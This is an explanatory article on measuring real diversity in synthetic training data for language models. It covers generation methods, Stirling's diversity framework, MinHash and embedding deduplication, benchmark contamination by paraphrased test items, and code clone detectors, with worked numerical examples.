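# Measuring real diversity in synthetic training data beyond surface deduplication

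## Synthetic data, rewording and the meanings of diversity

Synthetic data consists of training examples that a model wrote, rather than examples that developers collected from people. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can write by predicting one piece after another. Developers use synthetic data because the supply of usable web text has levelled off. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the latest response to that shortage. Unlike the web, a generator does not run out, so a developer who wants a million arithmetic problems can leave it running until it has produced them.

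A million synthetic problems may not be a million different problems. Every example has a surface form (its exact words, symbols and layout) and content (what it says or does). A model can write one problem in thousands of surface forms. Two examples with the same content but different surface forms are semantic duplicates, and a simple count of examples includes both.

The mistake does more harm when models train on the output of earlier models. Repeating this can cause model collapse, which *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a loss of coverage of the original data. Rare content disappears first and general quality declines later, so a developer needs a measure of diversity to notice the loss while the text still reads well.

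### How developers make synthetic data

The simplest method is what *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct prompting, which is generation from a topic and a format alone. A developer sends a prompt such as "Write an addition problem for eight-year-olds" many times. The replies differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens.

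Seed expansion starts from a small set of examples. *Self-Instruct* (2022) is the standard early case, with 175 hand-written tasks, 25 of them classification tasks. The model sees some of the seeds, writes similar new instructions and then answers them, and a filter removes the poor ones. The seeds show the model what a good task looks like, and more varied seeds should produce more varied tasks. *QueST* (2025) lists some refinements, such as adding personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, or having the model turn an existing problem into a harder one.

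Other developers have the model rewrite whole documents. Niklaus and colleagues test one prompt that starts "Rewrite the document to create a mathematical word problem", and others that call for a table, a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) separates this kind of rewriting from textbook-style generation, in which the model composes the material itself. Within rewriting, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) distinguishes rephrasing, which keeps the meaning and polishes the surface form, from reformatting, which gives the same content a new structure.

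A faithful rephrasing is thus a semantic duplicate of its source by design. That does no harm if each document yields one rewrite, since the new collection then covers about as much ground as the old one. Ten rewrites of each document give a collection ten times as large that covers no more ground. (A rewrite into a word problem is harder to classify, because the problem may call for a calculation that the document never performs.)

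Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, use rewording to vary the number of underlying problems in a dataset while keeping its size fixed. They start with *n* school arithmetic problems, pick *k* as seeds, and have a model rewrite each seed (*n* − *k*)/*k* times. The seeds and rewrites therefore always total *n*, whatever the value of *k*. With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, each seed gets 99 rewrites.

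### Why the same content comes back

Direct prompting doesn't use such a list of sources, and its outputs repeat for a different reason. Lingo and Chhajer (2026) point out in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* that each call to the model starts from a blank context. The model therefore cannot avoid repeating what it wrote in earlier calls, and it returns to its most probable outputs.

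For example, suppose that a model prompted for an addition problem writes about fruit with probability 0.4 and uses one particular unusual idea with probability 0.0001. A thousand calls will yield about 400 fruit problems, but the chance that the unusual idea appears at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or a little under 10%. Raising that chance to one half takes about 6,900 calls, which will also produce about 2,800 fruit problems.

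Lingo and Chhajer argue that raising the temperature to increase diversity changes the choice of words but not the choice of concepts. This is slightly too strong, since the opening words of a problem often settle its topic, and a higher temperature can change those words and the topic with them. But most of the tokens in a text come after that point, where extra randomness mostly produces new phrasing, along with a few more errors.

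The training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant can narrow its output further. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they preferred. People tend to prefer what is familiar, a tendency known as typicality bias, and the model learns this preference. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, name this bias as one reason characters in machine-written stories are so often called Elara or Elias.

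Repetition in model output is not inevitable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that a model's output can be either less or more varied than that of the people it imitates, depending on the model and the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also links the loss of diversity to the training data as well as the training method. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) describes models as able to produce varied work but mostly not doing so unless the prompt requests it. Developers of synthetic data sets therefore have to measure diversity rather than assume it is low or high.

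### Putting a number on likeness

Measuring diversity requires a way to compare two examples that ignores trivial differences in wording. The usual tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model produces the list and is trained to give similar texts similar numbers. Lingo and Chhajer use embeddings of 1,536 numbers. They give the example of two product ideas, "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which share no words but have nearly identical embeddings.

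Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. For lists *u* and *v*, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The maximum score is 1. The short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. A score is hard to interpret on its own, because two replies to one prompt share a topic and a format and so will look fairly similar whatever ideas they contain. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore insist on a baseline. They propose using the similarity between replies that express different ideas in response to the same prompt.

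Loss gradients can be used to compare examples by their effect on a model in training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. The gradient has one entry for each of the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Together the entries point towards higher loss, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Two examples with nearly parallel gradients therefore teach the model nearly the same thing. An example's gradient changes as the model learns, unlike its embedding, which stays the same unless the text or the embedding model changes.

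### Twelve word problems

All of these tools assume some idea of which differences matter, and a tiny data set shows how hard that idea is to define. The data set starts as twelve identical copies of one problem: "Maya has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does she have now?" Three changes follow, each applied to the result of the previous one.

| No. | First change: name and objects | Second change: numbers | Third change: reasoning | Final answer |
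|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya, apples | 3, 4 | add | 7 |
| 2 | Omar, pencils | 12, 9 | add | 21 |
| 3 | Ingrid, stamps | 30, 45 | add | 75 |
| 4 | Tomás, marbles | 8, 3 | subtract | 5 |
| 5 | Aiko, shells | 20, 6 | subtract | 14 |
| 6 | Kwame, buttons | 51, 17 | subtract | 34 |
| 7 | Leila, eggs | 4, 6 | multiply | 24 |
| 8 | Pavel, candles | 7, 5 | multiply | 35 |
| 9 | Rosa, beads | 9, 11 | multiply | 99 |
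| 10 | Sam, cards | 10, 6 | add, then halve | 8 |
| 11 | Nadia, books | 13, 5 | add, then halve | 9 |
| 12 | Viktor, plums | 26, 14 | add, then halve | 20 |

After the first change, problem 4 reads "Tomás has 3 marbles and buys 4 more." The set is now clearly more diverse for someone training a name recogniser, a program that marks the personal names in a text, because it contains twelve names instead of twelve examples of one name. However, every name is still the first word of the same sentence, so a recogniser trained only on this set might simply learn to mark the first word. For someone teaching arithmetic, the set has hardly changed, because all twelve problems are still 3 + 4.

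The second change gives each problem its own numbers, so Tomás now has 8 marbles and buys 3 more. This doesn't help the name recogniser, but it helps a lot when a model is learning to add, because 12 + 9 involves carrying a ten and 3 + 4 does not. If the model can already add and is being taught which operation a story requires, the set is as uniform as before, because the answer is "add" in all twelve cases.

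Only the third change helps with that aim. Tomás gives away 3 of his 8 marbles, Leila has 4 boxes of 6 eggs, and Sam buys 6 cards to go with 10 and splits the pile equally with a friend. A solver must now read each story to know which operations to use.

So whether a dataset is more diverse depends on what the diversity is for. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, take this point from the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar, who holds that the reason for wanting diversity determines which measure of it is adequate. They also find that papers in the field seldom give that reason.

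### Variety, balance and disparity

Even once the purpose is fixed, a set can be diverse in different ways. In the standard account, *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007), the policy researcher Andy Stirling looked across ecology, economics and energy policy and found that "diversity" refers to the same three properties in all of them. Each property is necessary for diversity, but none is sufficient on its own.

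Variety is the number of kinds present. If we classify word problems by the reasoning they need, the twelve problems have a variety of one before the third change and four after it.

Balance is how evenly the examples are spread across the kinds. The final set has three problems of each kind. A set with nine addition problems and one of each other kind would have the same variety but much worse balance.

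Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. In Stirling's example, twenty varieties of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Among the word problems, "add, then halve" is similar to "add", so replacing it with a problem about percentages would raise the disparity without changing the variety or the balance.

Stirling also offers a formula that combines the three:

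*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the set that belongs to kind *i*, *d*ᵢⱼ is the difference between kinds *i* and *j*, and the sum counts each pair of different kinds once. Before the third change there is only one kind, so *D* is 0. Afterwards there are four equally common kinds, which form six pairs. If every difference equals 1, *D* is 6 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.375 for this even set and 0.208 for the lopsided set with nine additions. If "add" and "add, then halve" differ by only 0.2 and the others stay at 1, the even set's score drops to 0.325.

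Stirling presents *D* as a tool for exploring different judgements and does not claim that it is the one true index. Estève and colleagues set the formula aside because later work found flaws in it, and the twelve problems illustrate one. Stirling requires that, for given kinds and differences, equal shares should score highest. Yet with the difference of 0.2 in place, a set with two additions, four subtractions, four multiplications and two of "add, then halve" scores 0.339, which is higher than the even set. One could defend the result because addition and "add, then halve" are so similar that they arguably deserve a smaller combined share, but balance would then mean something other than equal shares.

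A deeper difficulty is that all three properties depend on how the texts are divided into kinds. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* points out that variety can never exceed the number of types in the classification. Someone who treats addition with carrying as a separate kind will count five kinds in the final set, where the table has four. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to assign texts to kinds: use labels that come with the data, let a program group similar texts, or treat every text as its own kind. The last option avoids having to decide what the kinds are, but it gives the word problems a variety of twelve and perfect balance from the first change onwards, even though that change replaced only Maya and her apples. The assessment then depends on disparity, and so on whether the chosen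 measure of difference can distinguish a new name from a new line of reasoning.

### Diversity and quality

Twelve strings of random letters would do very well on all of these measures, because no two would match or even resemble each other, but they would teach a model nothing. Twelve copies of the problem about Maya fail in the opposite way, since they are clear and correct but almost entirely redundant.

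Quality therefore needs its own measure. Wang and colleagues measure it against a reference set, a collection whose range the synthetic data is meant to cover. Their fidelity score depends on how close each generated text is to its nearest neighbour in the reference set, and their diversity score depends on how well the generated texts spread across the whole set. With the twelve finished problems as the reference set, twelve copies of problem 1 would have perfect fidelity but poor diversity. The random strings would have poor fidelity, however much they varied.

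The two goals can conflict. Stirling observes that deliberate diversification means including options one would otherwise rank lower, and therefore keeps the performance of the parts and the value of their diversity as separate terms. How much performance to give up for diversity again depends on the purpose. Estève and colleagues report that some researchers want low diversity in answers to factual questions and high diversity in stories.

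Errors complicate the tradeoff further, because wrong examples are often unusual. If a generator wrongly states that Maya ends up with 9 apples, its solution differs in content from every correct one, and a naive score counts it as added diversity. Any count of distinct examples therefore has to exclude invalid ones.

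## What surface deduplication catches and what it misses

After removing invalid examples, a developer usually runs surface deduplication, which removes examples whose characters or word sequences match exactly or nearly. Engineers developed these methods largely for web text, where much of the repetition is copying. Language models repeat content mostly by rewording it, which these methods have a much harder time detecting.

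### Exact hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never share one. A program can therefore find copies by comparing codes instead of whole documents.

Exact deduplication hashes each document and keeps one copy of any that share a hash. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of web crawls and kept 41.4 billion, or 22.4%. But changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so the method finds only exact copies. A model that picks its tokens at random seldom writes a long text twice in the same words, so a million rewordings of one problem could all pass this test.

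### Counting shared word sequences

Methods for finding near-duplicates break each text into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, tokens or characters. The problem "Maya has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does she have now?" has 15 words and therefore 14 two-word runs, or bigrams: "Maya has", "has 3", "3 apples" and so on. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either:

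J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If "gets" replaces "buys", the old and new versions share 12 bigrams and each has 2 of its own, so their similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. Replacing 4 with 9 instead gives the same similarity, although only this replacement changes the sum.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare one by one. *SEDD* (2025) describes the standard solution, which combines MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing.

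MinHash replaces each text's set of n-grams with a short list of numbers, called a signature. For each number in the list, a hash function assigns a number to every n-gram, and the program keeps the smallest one in each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, because every n-gram that occurs in either text is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the texts' smallest numbers match exactly when that n-gram occurs in both. For the pair that shares 12 bigrams out of 16, the chance is 12/16.

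One match is weak evidence, so the program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions. The share of these functions that produce a match estimates the Jaccard similarity, with a typical error of about 0.04 when the true value is 0.8.

Locality-sensitive hashing finds similar signatures without comparing every pair. It cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and puts two texts in the same bucket if they agree on a whole band. Only texts that share a bucket go on to a closer comparison. If two texts have similarity *s*, they agree on a given band with probability *s*^*r*, and they disagree on all *b* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The probability that the method retrieves the pair is therefore

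*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of 5 numbers and a similarity of 0.8, each band matches with probability 0.8^5, or 0.328. The chance that all 20 bands fail is 0.672^20, or about 0.0004, so *P*, the probability that at least one band matches, is about 0.9996. At a similarity of 0.2, each band matches with probability 0.00032 and *P* is about 0.006. *P* is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.4, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.80 at 0.6.

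The steep part of this curve lies near (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which is 0.55 here. Splitting the same 100 numbers into 10 bands of 10 would move it to about 0.79, leaving fewer candidates to check but missing more borderline pairs. Comparing the candidates exactly can remove false matches, but it can't find pairs that never shared a bucket.

### A paraphrased pair

Maya's problem can be reworded like this: "There are 3 apples in Maya's bag. She adds 4 more from the shop. What is the total number of apples?" The sum is the same, but this version has 20 bigrams and shares only "3 apples" and "4 more" with the original, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/32, or 0.0625. With 20 bands of 5, the probability of retrieving the pair is about 1 in 52,000. Even if the pair were retrieved, an exact comparison would reject it.

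Lowering the threshold enough to catch the paraphrase would also catch a problem that calls for different arithmetic: "Tomás has 8 marbles and gives away 3. How many marbles does he have now?" This problem calls for subtraction, but it and Maya's original share two of their 26 combined bigrams, "how many" and "have now". Their similarity is therefore 0.077, which is higher than the paraphrase's similarity to the original.

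### Surface filters in current practice

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes how the AI company Reflection prepared the data for its language model Beam. Hashing reduced 245 billion web pages to 97 billion documents. Near-duplicate removal then cut the web text, excluding a separate non-English portion, from 111.0 trillion to 52.7 trillion tokens.

For the tasks used in later training, the team compares runs of seven characters. MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing find likely matches, and the program then computes their exact Jaccard similarity. Two training samples count as duplicates at 0.95 or above. If either sample belongs to a test set, the threshold drops to 0.80 to catch more possible leaks. In short texts, even a small edit can bring the similarity below both thresholds. Changing one digit in Maya's problem gives a similarity of 0.79, so both versions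 would stay in the training set, as would most versions that replace a word with a synonym.

Jaccard similarity also fails when a short question sits inside a long document. If a test question has 100 distinct n-grams and all of them occur in a document with 10,000, the similarity is only 0.01. For its initial training data, the team therefore measures containment, the share of the question's n-grams that occur in the document, which is 100% in this example. It removes any document that contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-token runs.

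The Reflection Team says its near-duplicate check "does not assess semantic similarity" and that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can score low. For competitive programming data, the team also uses embeddings to flag possible paraphrases and has a language model assess whether a training solution would solve a test task with only mechanical changes.

### Diversity scores based on wording

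Researchers also use surface form to score the diversity of a whole data set. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others using BLEU, a machine translation measure of shared n-grams, and averages the scores. A low average indicates diversity. The compression ratio is the size of the data divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low ratio also indicates diversity.

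A few synonyms can improve all of these scores. Two copies of Maya's problem contain 28 bigrams, 14 of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.5. Replacing "has" with "owns" and "buys" with "gets" in one copy creates four new bigrams and raises the score to 18/28, or 0.64. Self-BLEU falls because only 10 of the 14 bigrams in each text now occur in the other, and the pair compresses less well. Both copies still pose the same arithmetic problem. Changing two numbers instead would have raised distinct-2 by the same amount.

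Distinct-n also depends on the amount of text, because common phrases recur as a collection grows. Li and colleagues measured it on samples of 50 million documents at several stages of their pipeline. After deduplication, a sample had 4.73 million different n-grams among 8.46 billion, a ratio of 0.00056. Their final selection favoured longer documents. A sample from it had more different n-grams, 5.13 million, but among 14.57 billion, so the ratio fell by more than a third to 0.00035.

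Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared raw and rewritten web text in *Recycling the Web*. They had a language model reason about the purpose of each web page and then write an improved version. They counted the different bigrams in random samples, once with the number of documents fixed and once with the number of tokens fixed. Raw text had the most in both comparisons. With tokens fixed, the rewritten text had slightly fewer than raw text and slightly more than three other synthetic collections: Wikipedia-style rephrasings, question-and-answer pairs and extracted knowledge. With documents fixed, it had about as many as the rephrasings and more than the other two.

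These counts show that the synthetic text had a narrower range of phrasing, but not necessarily a narrower range of content. A model that rewrites every page in the same polished prose will use fewer bigrams even if it keeps every fact. Nguyen and colleagues also filtered the raw and rewritten collections separately, and the two shared only about 18% of their source documents, so the samples came largely from different pages. The lower embedding similarity between originals and rewrites suggests that the rewriting sometimes added content, so the text with fewer bigrams could even contain more information.

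### Semantic duplicates of test questions

A more direct test of surface filters starts with pairs that have the same content and counts how many the filters remove. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* while investigating whether reworded test questions leak into training data.

The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. The search covered a 1% sample of the initial training text and all of the later instruction data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used an embedding model to compute the cosine similarity between each test problem and each training text. They focused on two programming benchmarks, MBPP (beginners' Python tasks) and CodeForces (competition problems). For each problem, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five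 training sets, then drew either the closest 100 or a random 100 from these.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then judged each pair, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash accepted. The standard for a duplicate was broader than having the same meaning. A training text counted if it posed the same task or a harder task that included the test task, or if it supplied the key insight. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the string problem into the list problem.

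The researchers checked the judge, Gemini, by labelling 190 pairs by hand. Gemini accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labelled exact or equivalent. Where the training task included the test task, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates in any category.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among their closest 100 matches. Spiesberger and colleagues treat such figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported and the search covered only part of the data. That reasoning is weaker for a count of problems with at least one match. If the judge accepts 4.5% of unrelated pairs, as it did for MBPP in the hand-labelled check, a hundred unrelated pairs will produce four or five false matches, and the figure then depends on the second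 check to remove them. But about 40% of the sampled MBPP matches were duplicates, far more than errors at that rate could explain.

The researchers then ran the confirmed pairs through the filters that AI developers have published, along with some standard alternatives:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: match of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: overlap of 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
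| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at Jaccard 0.8, with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A pair is one test problem and one training text that the judge confirmed as its duplicate. The percentages in each column are shares of these pairs, not of the test problems or the training data. There were 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, so the MinHash figure of 0.09% is a single pair, and all the filters together removed 125.

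The table probably understates how well the filters work on unfiltered data, because Olmo's developers had already run their own filter, which would have removed some easy matches before the search began. The broad definition of a duplicate also makes the filters look worse. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems looked different and shared only an algorithm, so a filter that compares wording should not be expected to match them.

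Even when only verbatim restatements and paraphrases in the same language count as duplicates, the filters still miss many of them. These two forms made up 25.2% of the CodeForces pairs, or about 290. The filters missed more than half of these, even if all 125 pairs they removed were of these two forms. For MBPP, the two forms made up 21.5% of a sample of 1,200 pairs, while the filters together removed 0.57% of all pairs.

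In one of the training experiments, reworded problems also raised accuracy about as much as exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that test reasoning. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3% with exact copies and to between 86.0% and 87.9% with semantic duplicates. With training texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates, accuracy was between 65.3% and 68.6%. The gain also appeared with four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 examples, a rate meant to match real training data. At the end of training, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without duplicates.

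Other benchmarks gave different results. On the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered versions lowered accuracy. On MBPP, exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy on the other half by 2.4 points, while semantic duplicates raised it by 7.2. Those duplicates included alternative solutions in Python, so a second version of a known problem can still improve a model, even though it adds nothing to the number of distinct problems.

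### Deduplication with embeddings

One remedy is to compare embeddings instead of words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas et al., 2023) introduced the version that many later pipelines follow. NVIDIA, which includes it in its data tools, describes five steps: compute an embedding for each document, group the embeddings into clusters, compute cosine similarities within each cluster, mark pairs above a threshold as duplicates, and keep one document from each group of duplicates.

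Comparing texts only within clusters reduces the number of comparisons for a million texts from 500 billion to about 500 million, if the texts are split into 1,000 equal clusters. The method misses any duplicates that fall into different clusters. In its original test, *SemDeDup* removed half of a subset of LAION, a collection of web images with captions, with minimal loss of performance. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applies the same approach to video, with 10,000 clusters, and reports removing about 30% of the training data.

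Li and colleagues used embeddings to deduplicate web text after MinHash had reduced it from 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion. The embedding step removed another 19.4%. Many of the removed pages followed a template, such as salary calculators for different states, and some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of pages. Whether these pages are semantically equivalent, as Li and colleagues call them, depends on what the data is for. A model learns little about the page format from the fiftieth calculator, but that calculator may be the only page with its state's figures.

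If the similarity threshold is too low, the program deletes texts that merely share a subject. Specialised documents are especially at risk because they use the same technical terms, so the program removes rare material that a diverse data set needs. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs at different levels of similarity, 85.0% of the matches between 0.90 and 0.92 were false, as were 37.5% of those between 0.99 and 1.00. They therefore stopped deleting documents because of a single match. Each match now adds up to 8 points, depending on its similarity, and the program deletes a document only when its total passes 10. This lowered the error rates in those two ranges to 44.4% and 28.0%, so the program still wrongly deletes a lot of text.

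If the threshold is too high, rewordings stay in the data. They inflate the apparent number of examples and use up training time. Li and colleagues found that models performed worse without the embedding step.

No single cosine threshold avoids both missed duplicates and false matches in every dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of matches above 0.8 in the Olmo data were duplicates, while most matches at 0.90 in Li and colleagues' web data were not. The two groups used different embedding models, texts and standards for a duplicate, so a developer has to label some pairs from their own data before choosing a threshold.

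The choice also depends on which error is worse. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) prepared factual claims for training a fact-checking model and found that MinHash missed paraphrases. It added an embedding filter with a threshold of 0.70 between training claims, to force variety, and 0.90 between training and test claims. The Reflection Team did the opposite with its Jaccard thresholds, setting a higher one within the training data than against test items, because it was more concerned about leaks.

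## Using clone detectors on generated code

Software engineers were looking for reworded duplicates in code long before synthetic data existed, because a programmer who fixes a bug in one copy may miss the others. They built tools called clone detectors, which search for matching fragments. Engineers call a matching pair a code clone and sort clones into four types by how the two fragments differ. A developer can run the same tools on model-written programs and use the matches to estimate how many different programs there are.

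### Four versions of one function

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, illustrate the types with a function that adds up the integers from 1 to *n*. The versions here follow theirs, starting with this one:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    k = 1
    while k <= n:
        total = total + k
        k = k + 1
    return total
```

A Type 1 clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments:

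```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0    # running sum
    k = 1

    while k <= n:
        total = total + k
        k = k + 1
    return total
```

A Type 2 clone may also change names and fixed values:

```python
def add_up(limit):
    s = 0
    j = 1
    while j <= limit:
        s = s + j
        j = j + 1
    return s
```

A Type 3 clone may also add, remove or change whole statements. This one adds a line that converts the input to a whole number:

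```python
def sum_to(n):
    n = int(n)
    total = 0
    k = 1
    while k <= n:
        total = total + k
        k = k + 1
    return total
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The formula works because 1 and *n* add up to *n* + 1, as do 2 and *n* − 1, and so on. There are *n*/2 such pairs, so the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For *n* = 100, both the loop and the formula return 5,050.

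Two pieces of code can be clones without being semantic duplicates, because only the definition of Type 4 refers to what the code does. If the Type 2 version started with `j = 2`, it would still be a Type 2 clone, since only a fixed value would have changed, but it would return the wrong sum for every positive *n*. Changing `total = 0` to `total = 1` and the plus sign in the loop to a multiplication sign produces a Type 3 clone that computes factorials.

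Even the Type 4 pair gives the same result only for some inputs. For *n* = −2, the loop never runs, so that version returns 0, while the formula returns 1. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, note that some definitions of Type 4 require identical functionality, while others require only similar behaviour. The usual definition of Type 3 also sets no limit on how many statements may change, so it is unclear where Type 3 ends and Type 4 begins.

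### What the detectors compare

The simplest detectors compare text. They strip out comments, put the code into a standard layout and look for identical strings, which finds Type 1 clones. Token-based detectors cut the code into names, numbers and operators, and replace every name with the same placeholder. Both `total = total + k` and `s = s + j` become `name = name + name`, so these detectors find Type 2 clones as well. (They also lose some information, because `k = k + k` now looks the same too.)

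NiCad, a widely used detector, parses code to give it a standard layout, optionally replaces names, and then compares the results line by line. The user sets the share of lines that may differ. The Type 3 version above has eight lines, one of which is new, so 12.5% of its lines have no match in the original. NiCad would report the two as clones with a limit of 20%, but not with a limit of 10%.

Other detectors compare syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest. In the original function, for example, the loop contains two assignments, and each assignment contains an addition. An extra statement adds one branch and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, so these detectors can find Type 3 clones.

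A program dependence graph is further removed from the text. It has a node for each statement, linked to the statements whose values it uses and to any condition that controls whether it runs. Swapping the lines `total = 0` and `k = 1` changes the order of the tree's branches but not the graph, because neither line uses the other's value. *HyClone* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports that such graphs take too much computation for large collections. They also don't help with the formula, which has no loop to match.

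Some detectors learn from examples to find Type 4 clones. A neural network turns code into an embedding, and the detector reports a clone if two embeddings are similar enough or if a classifier trained on labelled pairs accepts them. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano et al., 2025) tests three detectors that take different inputs. CodeBERT takes the code as text, ASTNN takes pieces of its syntax tree, and CodeGrid takes its tokens arranged on a grid, like an image. A developer can also skip the special training and prompt a general language model with both fragments, asking for a yes or no answer on whether they are clones.

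Liang and colleagues' HyClone adds a step that runs the code. A language model first judges whether two Python functions are clones. If it classifies them as non-clones, it writes a set of test inputs for each function, and HyClone runs both functions on both sets, leaving out inputs that cause errors. The pair counts as a clone if the outputs agree on at least 80% of each set. No method, including running a limited number of tests, can determine for every pair of programs whether they are clones.

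Liang and colleagues tested HyClone on 751 pairs. GPT-4o-mini alone had a recall of 0.06, meaning it found 8 of about 130 true clones. HyClone raised recall to 0.81 with 16 test inputs. Precision stayed close to 0.5, so about half of the reported clones were false. HyClone also labeled 17% of the non-clones as clones, compared with 1% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

The 80% rule may explain some of these errors. A function that tests whether a number is odd and one that tests whether it is prime agree on 16 of the numbers from 1 to 20, all except 1, 2, 9 and 15. That is exactly 80%, so HyClone would accept them as clones on those inputs. But the leniency is also useful, because HyClone would still accept the loop and the formula for the sum if up to a fifth of the inputs were −2 or lower.

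### From matched pairs to a count

A clone detector reports pairs of matching programs, but a developer wants to know how many distinct programs there are. The usual method is to draw each program as a point and each match as a line between two points. Programs connected by a chain of lines form a group, and a program without matches forms its own group. The number of groups measures variety, and their sizes show how evenly the programs are spread across them.

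Suppose a data set has seven programs that compute two distinct functions: three sum with a loop, two sum with the formula, and two compute factorials with a loop. A detector that cannot match the summing loops with the formulas will find three groups, of sizes 3, 2 and 2. If it also links one summing loop to a factorial loop, because only a couple of lines differ, those two groups merge. The detector then reports the correct number of groups, two, but one mixes sums with factorials and the other holds only the formulas. A correct count therefore does not show that the groups are correct, because a missed match and a false match can cancel out.

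In a larger data set, one false link can greatly change some figures while barely changing others. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 programs fall into two groups of 300, and the other 400 match nothing. If each unmatched program counts as its own group, there are 402 groups. If the detector wrongly links a program in one large group to a program in the other, the two groups merge. The number of groups falls only to 401, but the largest group grows from 300 programs to 600.

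This single false link among 499,500 pairs halves the effective number of distinct examples, which is one divided by the probability that two random draws are semantic duplicates. Before the false link, that probability is 0.3² + 0.3² + 400 × 0.001² = 0.1804, which gives an effective number of 5.5. Afterwards it is 0.6² + 400 × 0.001² = 0.3604, which gives 2.8.

Missed matches usually do less harm in large groups of duplicates. Suppose a detector misses half of all true matches at random. A group of ten duplicates has 45 possible links, and the links that remain will still connect the whole group about 98% of the time. A pair has only one link, so the detector will split it half the time. But real detectors don't miss matches at random, and a detector that never links a loop to a formula will split a group containing both, whatever its size.

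False matches become more harmful as the data set grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of programs. Ten thousand programs form about 50 million pairs. Even if all the programs are different, a detector that wrongly matches one pair in 5,000 will create about 10,000 false links, an average of two per program. If these errors fall at random, random graph theory predicts that about 80% of the programs will end up linked in one group, and that no such giant group will form if the false-match rate stays below about one in 10,000. HyClone's rate of 17% is more than a thousand times too high. Random programs may be easier to tell apart than the pairs in its test, but probably not by that much.

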